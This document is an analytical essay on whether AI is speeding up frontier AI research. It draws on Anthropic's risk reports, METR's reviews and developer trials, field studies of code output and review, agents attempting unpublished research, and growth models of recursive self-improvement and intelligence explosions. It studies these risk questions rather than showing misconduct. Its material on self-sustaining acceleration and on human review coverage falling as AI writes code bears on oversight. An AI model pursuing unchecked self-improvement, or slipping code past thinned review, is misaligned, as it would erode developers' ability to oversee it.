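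Anthropic's August risk report shows how much the wording of an estimate can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as described in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), looks less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

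The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with the calculated factor of 1.97, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.2. The exact number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, though it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

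METR (2026) had criticised an earlier risk report, which Anthropic published in February, for different reasons. Its review, published in May, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research showing that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

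### Surveys, merged code and automated work

The most striking internal figures come from informal polls on the company's Slack and are among the least reliable. Employees with access to the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their estimates for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier had been about half as high.

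Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a gain for one person does not translate directly into a gain for the company. If ten researchers each prepare experiments 12 times as fast but share the same computers, most of the new experiments will have to wait. The polls don't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, though, since Cotra calculates that doubling the overall pace might require about a tenfold increase in labour productivity.

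Anthropic reported in June, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share alone doesn't show how much faster the company works. Total output would be five times as high if people wrote as much code as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, but it would be unchanged if Claude merely replaced 80% of the lines people used to write.

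Anthropic's figure for total output is therefore more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate how this affects a researcher's total effective output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double that output in all the models.

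That condition is doubtful. AI often writes longer code than a person would, and because code now takes less effort to write, people build tools that they would previously have done without. If only half of the additional code were useful, output would have risen 4.5 times instead of eight. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. The result also concerns individual researchers, so even if the figure of two were correct, the models' progress would have accelerated by less than that.

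In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the estimates would be too high if the models overestimated AI's role. A change in how the models apply the definition of "led" could also be mistaken for a change in the work itself.

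Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads internal research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the assumed curve. The share was 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. If it keeps rising by about four percentage points a month, it passes 50% in February 2027 and 90% in November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped logistic curve through those two points, it passes 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Two observations aren't enough to tell which forecast is better. Progress may also slow once only the tasks hardest to automate are left.

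Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon become more important. McCandlish likewise read METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

OpenAI made similar claims about its own research in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announcing that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards its next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These figures describe what AI can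 do for researchers, but they don't include a measurement like METR's of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving.

### Naam's objection from real research tasks

Naam questions whether benchmark gains carry over to actual research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat. In November, he compared newer OpenAI data with the benchmark trend and described slow growth instead.

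METR's assessment answers only part of this objection. It provides evidence that a company's models can improve faster even while AI remains unreliable on long tasks, because researchers can divide the work and correct mistakes. Suppose a researcher splits an eight-hour job into 32 pieces of 15 minutes each, and AI succeeds on 80% of them. If checking each piece takes one minute and the researcher redoes the failures, the job takes about two hours and eight minutes, less than a third of the original time. If checking each piece takes five minutes, the job takes about four hours and a quarter. AI with a short time horizon on real tasks can therefore still produce a large speed-up if the work can be divided and checked quickly.

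The other part of the objection is that METR's figure of 1.9 comes from well-specified tasks, while research, Naam argues, is full of unclear requests and unexpected problems. Anthropic's models could have doubled their pace on the first kind of work and improved much less on the second. METR itself is uncertain how far the acceleration extends to broader, less clearly defined tasks.

Naam's evidence has the opposite gap, since it comes almost entirely from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had not released data of similar detail and quality. Any difference between OpenAI's results on real tasks and Anthropic's benchmark scores could reflect the companies, the kinds of work, or both. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to publish how often successive models completed the same kinds of real research requests, including those that researchers had described badly.

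## Trials and field data on AI-assisted work

Outside researchers can't run experiments inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but they can measure whether AI speeds up similar work elsewhere. Most have studied programmers, because programming is a large part of AI research and leaves detailed records. Their results range from a slowdown to a doubling of output. AI tools improved between the studies, which also define output differently.

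### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. For each of the 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

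The programmers had to define each task before the draw. Otherwise AI could have increased their apparent output without getting more done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. With the tasks fixed, the researchers could compare working times:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

AI increased the time these programmers took to complete tasks by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. Even after the trial, the programmers believed that AI had saved them 20%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but they thought it had taken about 80, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

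This gap is a reason to distrust any self-reported gains, including those in Anthropic's staff polls. But dividing other people's estimates by 1.5 would not correct them, because the error may vary with the person, the tool and the task.

The slowdown is weak evidence about other kinds of work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, such as the size of the projects and the programmers' experience with AI tools, and found evidence that five contributed, many of them specific to this setting. The researchers did not claim that AI was useless elsewhere, and they thought it quite possible that later models would speed up the same programmers.

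### Why the repeat was hard to interpret

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In results published in February (METR, 2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect on speed has improved. Taken at face value, the returning group's change from 19% more time with AI to 18% less would be an improvement by a factor of about 1.45 in less than a year.

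The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks from the trial for this reason. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 75% on the other three. AI would then cut the total from 20 hours to 14.1, a saving of about 30%. If the programmer held back those three tasks, the measured saving would be only 10%.

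Other programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Other participants worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls that he avoided submitting important or daunting tasks in case he had to do them without AI. The slowdown measured in that trial may therefore also give too pessimistic a picture of AI's effect on his work as a whole.

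METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed programmers up materially. That is reasonable, because programmers withheld some tasks from the trial, which probably made the measured gain too small. The trial can't show by how much. Repeating it every year wouldn't reveal the trend either, because programmers will withhold more tasks as AI becomes more useful, and the trials would therefore miss a growing part of the gain.

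METR has tried other methods, which have the opposite weakness. METR (2026) used records of how seven of its technical staff worked with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate that their AI-assisted tasks would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, an agent that cuts an eight-hour job to half an hour makes it 16 times faster, but if the result was worth only one hour of the person's time, the actual gain is half an hour.

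METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers, how much more value they produced with AI. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*, which also gives reasons to be sceptical that the gains are this large. Asking about value avoids counting low-value tasks as large gains, but the answers are still self-reports.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

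Company records include the tasks that programmers would have withheld from a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes proposed for inclusion in the shared code.

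In April 2026, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests each, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. He et al. attribute only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if one developer goes from 20 to 32 pull requests a month while these coworkers go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 1.6 / 1.2, or a factor of 1.33.

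The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI raised output at the company by a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, and the more productive ones may have used it more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

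The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown METR found in mature projects, although the newer projects also used more modern technology.

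Checking the code became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but damage that built up more slowly could have gone unnoticed.

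Evidence of the same shift in AI development itself is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI-written code. The share reviewed by another person was typically about eight percentage points lower for these pull requests than for the rest. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it.

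He and colleagues could not determine whether newer models raised output more than older ones. When they tested for an effect in August 2025, a month without a model release, they found one as large as those for actual releases. Developers were using AI more every month, which hid any effect of a particular model. The company they studied set no spending limit on AI tools and encouraged their use, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

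### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares generations of AI coding tools using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

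These figures suggest that the benefit of AI has grown with each generation of tools, but most of the gain is lost before the work becomes a finished product.

| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete raised the number of releases (finished versions of a program) by 10%, and interactive agents raised it by another 20%. Together they account for the whole increase of about 30%, so agents that work alone seem to have added almost nothing to releases, although they produced many more commits.

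Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by the human work that each stage still needs. Someone has to review a change, fit it into the rest of the program and decide when the program is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. If both inputs have equal weight, a single stage with this elasticity looks like this:

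Y = (½ X^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here X is the amount of code, H is human effort and Y is the output of the stage. If X and H are both 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises Y by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises Y by 26%. Even unlimited code wouldn't raise Y further unless people worked more or AI took over some of their work.

Human bottlenecks may not explain the whole decline. AI-written code tends to be longer, so 17 times as many lines represents less than 17 times as much work. Code can also be released some time after it is written.

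The gains shrink again when software reaches its users. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have appeared across four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet.

AI companies don't face this last obstacle with their research code, because they use it themselves. But their researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for computers and interpret the results. In spring 2026 Todd, following an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, reckoned that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd expected this to make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also requires compute.

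None of the gains in finished work comes close to the tenfold rise in labour productivity that Cotra thinks might be needed to double the overall pace. This gap is a reason to be cautious about attributing most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. It doesn't refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, because both field studies cover periods before METR's visit and Anthropic's researchers had access to stronger models than the developers in these studies.

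### AI agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project, not just write the code. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character.

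For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage and additional credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers like conference submissions. They gave one 2 points out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing servers and ran hundreds of experiments without help, except that the researchers had to fix a bug in the surrounding software. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

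Judgement was the agents' weak point. One planned to explore different approaches for 42 hours but settled on one after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small, unconvincing tests. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its paper had many of the same faults.

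Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some core team members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. But these problems are unlikely to explain scores as low as 1 and 2, especially since the agents' own AI reviewers had found many of the same faults.

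It is less clear how much the failures matter for the pace of AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that frontier development may depend mostly on improving well-defined measures, which agents do much better. If so, agents could speed up that development considerably without being able to write a good paper. This would fit the role of assistant that Anthropic's staff described to METR.

The experiment also covers only one point in time. Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the researchers could not test the company's strongest model, and stronger models have come out since. The researchers could measure progress by giving successive models new questions of the same kind, and they plan to do this with Fable 5 and others.

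### Revenue and adoption

Like Lewis, Todd thinks money is a good measure of progress, and he adds that revenue is harder to manipulate than benchmark scores. He found that the frontier AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

That apparent acceleration could arise without any company growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. In the invented example below, one company triples its revenue every year and a smaller one grows tenfold.

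| Year | Larger company | Smaller company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7 times |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9 times |

The total accelerates only because the faster-growing company makes up more of it. Todd recognised this. Once Anthropic had most of the revenue, Todd thought, it could either keep growing about tenfold, which would mean the whole industry's growth was accelerating, or slow to OpenAI's rate because it had no more customers to win from OpenAI.

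The share of US firms that use AI has risen much more slowly, from 18% to 22% in eight months. Both figures come from the same Census Bureau question, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok both cited in August 2026. The two trends are compatible because the share counts each firm once, however much it spends. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. An adoption survey would not have shown this twentyfold increase, since the company already used AI.

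Revenue, by contrast, exaggerates how much faster people work, because a supplier's revenue can grow twentyfold while its customer's output doesn't even double. Over those same nine months, pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold, so the company spent more than ten times as much on AI for each one. That may still have been a good bargain, since $856 is a small part of a developer's monthly pay.

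## Models of feedback and diminishing returns in AI research

Trials and company records can show how much AI helps with a given piece of work, but not whether that help will compound. Better AI could speed up the research that improves it, but faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. To work out which effect is stronger, economists use a growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, applies it to AI.

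### The growth equation

Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer needs half as much compute to reach the same level of ability, and let R be research effort. In suitable units,

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly the growth rate responds to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. A lower value means researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and effort stays constant, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

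With constant effort and any β above zero, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Steady exponential progress therefore requires more and more effort. If both A and R grow at constant rates, then

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If the ratio is 1, a company that triples its research effort every year will also triple its efficiency every year. Progress that looks like a straight line on a chart can therefore depend on a very steep rise in resources.

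Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A in the first equation gives

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. In the table, the first doubling always takes a year.

| Doubling of efficiency | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ = 0.5, β = 1 |
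|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |

In the first case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. That is impossible, so the equation has to break down at some point, but it might hold for many doublings first.

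Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without any growth in staff, training compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of research isn't enough for this. In the last column of the table, machines do all the research and progress still slows down. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines.

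### How quickly ideas get harder to find

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises a study by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which found that research effort had risen while research productivity had fallen across a range of industries, products and firms. AI research has also used up some easy gains. Tadepalli cites removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. A developer can make each improvement only once.

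So β is very probably above zero, but that doesn't rule out acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and build on shared results, which can speed up progress even if each new improvement takes more work. For AI, acceleration depends on whether β is smaller than λ.

Researchers estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Davidson and Houlden (2025), Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Eth and Davidson (2025).

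| Study | Field | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | none given | 1–4 |

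Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. Small differences in the data can also move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92, by that of research staff, 0.86, both on a natural logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year, a rate of 1.10 on that scale, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Combining Tadepalli's figure for efficiency with their figure for effort gives 0.84, while the opposite combination gives 1.28.

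Research effort has also become harder to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An analyst who counted only staff would miss this growth and overestimate the returns. Similarly, a faster pace at Anthropic doesn't by itself mean that returns have improved, because the company may be putting much more AI labour into research.

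### When AI can do only some of the tasks

In the simple model, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, only some of which AI can do, and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work AI gets done per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

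The table's estimate of 1.07 is for efficiency. For capability, Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45, based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of its tasks. In these data, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. In a simulation that drew the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect only how widely the published estimates differ.

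Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, but the estimate for capability may be less reliable. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed because of poor judgement even though they could work for days. If research contains short tasks that AI can't do, a longer horizon will automate less of it than the formula predicts.

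### Adding compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need to test their ideas. The usual way to include it is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which L is labour by people and AI, and K is compute for experiments:

R = L^a × K^(1−a)

The exponent a is the weight of labour. If K stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to A, progress speeds up only when aλ is greater than β, so the return λ/β has to exceed 1/a instead of 1.

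Cotra uses 0.5 for a, and Greenblatt uses 0.55. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 for technological research in general, because labour accounts for about 70% of US spending on research and development. The required returns are 2, 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is the only central estimate above that exceeds any of these thresholds, and it is below 2. The need for experiments therefore makes a self-sustaining acceleration considerably less likely if compute stays fixed.

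Cobb–Douglas still lets labour make up for missing compute without limit. A more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), doesn't have to:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other, as in Demirer and colleagues' model of software releases. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. The next table shows research effort as labour grows and compute stays at 1.

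| Labour | σ = 2 (good substitutes) | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If labour is a poor substitute for compute, even unlimited labour can only double research effort. Better researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully, but they still need compute to run them. The limit rises in proportion to compute (K), so a company can raise it by buying more chips.

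Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, progress can accelerate without limit only if β is negative, meaning that every discovery makes the next one easier. But then even a fixed team of human researchers would make faster and faster progress without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

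### Why the estimates of substitution conflict

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money buys more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. The more easily compute and researchers can replace each other, the more it switches. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes. At that elasticity, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per researcher.

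The companies might instead have bought the compute because, as their models grew, they needed larger experiments to find out what would work at full size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which K is the number of experiments near the size of the best models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the model allows. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

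The data can't settle which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second regression therefore has training compute on both sides, which leaves little for wages and prices to explain. The one-third ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same company and year, Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs. The two ratios differ by a factor of about 27, which is large enough to matter even though the sources may define research compute differently.

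If small experiments reliably predict what will happen in large models, a clever researcher can learn a lot from little compute. However, some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a small test can miss much of their value.

A direct experiment would be more informative than records of purchases. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and then compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

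### Cotra's calculation

Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and estimates how much more productive researchers must have become to explain this. If training compute has not grown faster, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

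The next step uses a Cobb–Douglas production function with equal weights for labour and experiment compute. If compute grows no faster than before, a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much labour, because labour must rise by the square of the speed-up. Other assumptions give different results.

| How labour and compute combine | Labour needed for 2 times the algorithmic progress | Labour needed for 3 times |
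|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.55 | 3.5 times | 7.4 times |
| Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| CES, σ = 0.8 | 4.6 times | 13.7 times |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

The last row also lets us test the model against METR's findings. If AI labour caused most of a doubling, labour and compute can't be such poor substitutes, at least at present levels. This inference depends on METR's attribution, which could be wrong because Anthropic may have expanded its compute for experiments at the same time. If that compute were twice its usual level, Cotra's range of 4 to 9 times would fall to 2 to 4.5 times.

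Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growth in compute offset this at the old pace, but faster progress uses up ideas faster. Suppose efficiency normally triples every year, λ and β are both 1, and algorithmic progress doubles its pace. At first, labour has to be four times its usual level. After six months, efficiency is 1.7 times as high as it would have been, so research effort has to rise by another factor of 1.7 to keep up the new pace. Because labour has an exponent of one half, it has to triple, to 12 times its usual level. After a year, it has to be 36 times its usual level.

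Cotra's own figure, after several months of AI-driven acceleration, is about 10 times, with substantially more or less still plausible. The example suggests that this is reasonable for about half a year. It also makes it hard to believe that AI labour alone doubled the pace of progress throughout the year from October 2025, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more at the start.

A tenfold uplift in this sense means that every researcher thinks, reads, types and does everything else ten times as fast. This is a bigger change than a tenfold increase in staff, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. She notes that the figure is close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's staff polls, but the polls are weak evidence, so the match adds little.

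### Kwa's calculation from merged code

Kwa works in the opposite direction, from what researchers produce to how much faster research should go. Kwa starts with Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per contributor by the second quarter of 2026, and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In a Cobb–Douglas model, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

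The gain in total output hardly depends on how well code can replace other research work. Suppose code is a poor substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5. Researchers would then shift time to other work as coding got faster, so the amount of code could rise eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. They would spend 17% of their time on code, and their total output would rise 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, with an elasticity of 3, they would spend nearly all their time coding. The same eightfold rise would then require AI to make coding only about four times as fast, and total output would rise 3.1-fold.

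The result depends on the value of the extra code. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, near the middle of that range, would reduce Anthropic's 8-fold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, a researcher's output rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

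With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require an uplift of 3.5. If this speed-up applies only to algorithms, and training compute, the source of the other half of progress, contributes at its old rate, the overall pace rises by a factor of only about 1.4, near the lower end of METR's range of 1.3 to 3.

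Cotra's tenfold uplift is much larger than Kwa's, partly because it refers to October, when Anthropic's researchers had stronger models. But faster coding is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Kwa's model, a tenfold uplift from code alone would require 100 times as much code. If code had stayed at eight times its old level, researchers would have had to do everything else about 12 times as fast. In April, Anthropic had described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Either AI became far more useful for the rest of the work within six months, or researchers needed less than a tenfold uplift.

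### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength. In their data, multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by 6.5 points. If the return to research effort is 1, that gain must multiply research effort by at least 2.7 for the next 6.5 points to come just as fast, which is about 15% more research effort per ECI point.

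Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with what Anthropic's employees reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when trials had not yet found a clear benefit from AI coding tools. By spring 2026, employees estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to a gain of 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the employees' estimate is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining.

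They also think this feedback is getting stronger. One sign is Anthropic's comparison of Claude models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. An average over 16 points would hide a recent rise in the benefit per point.

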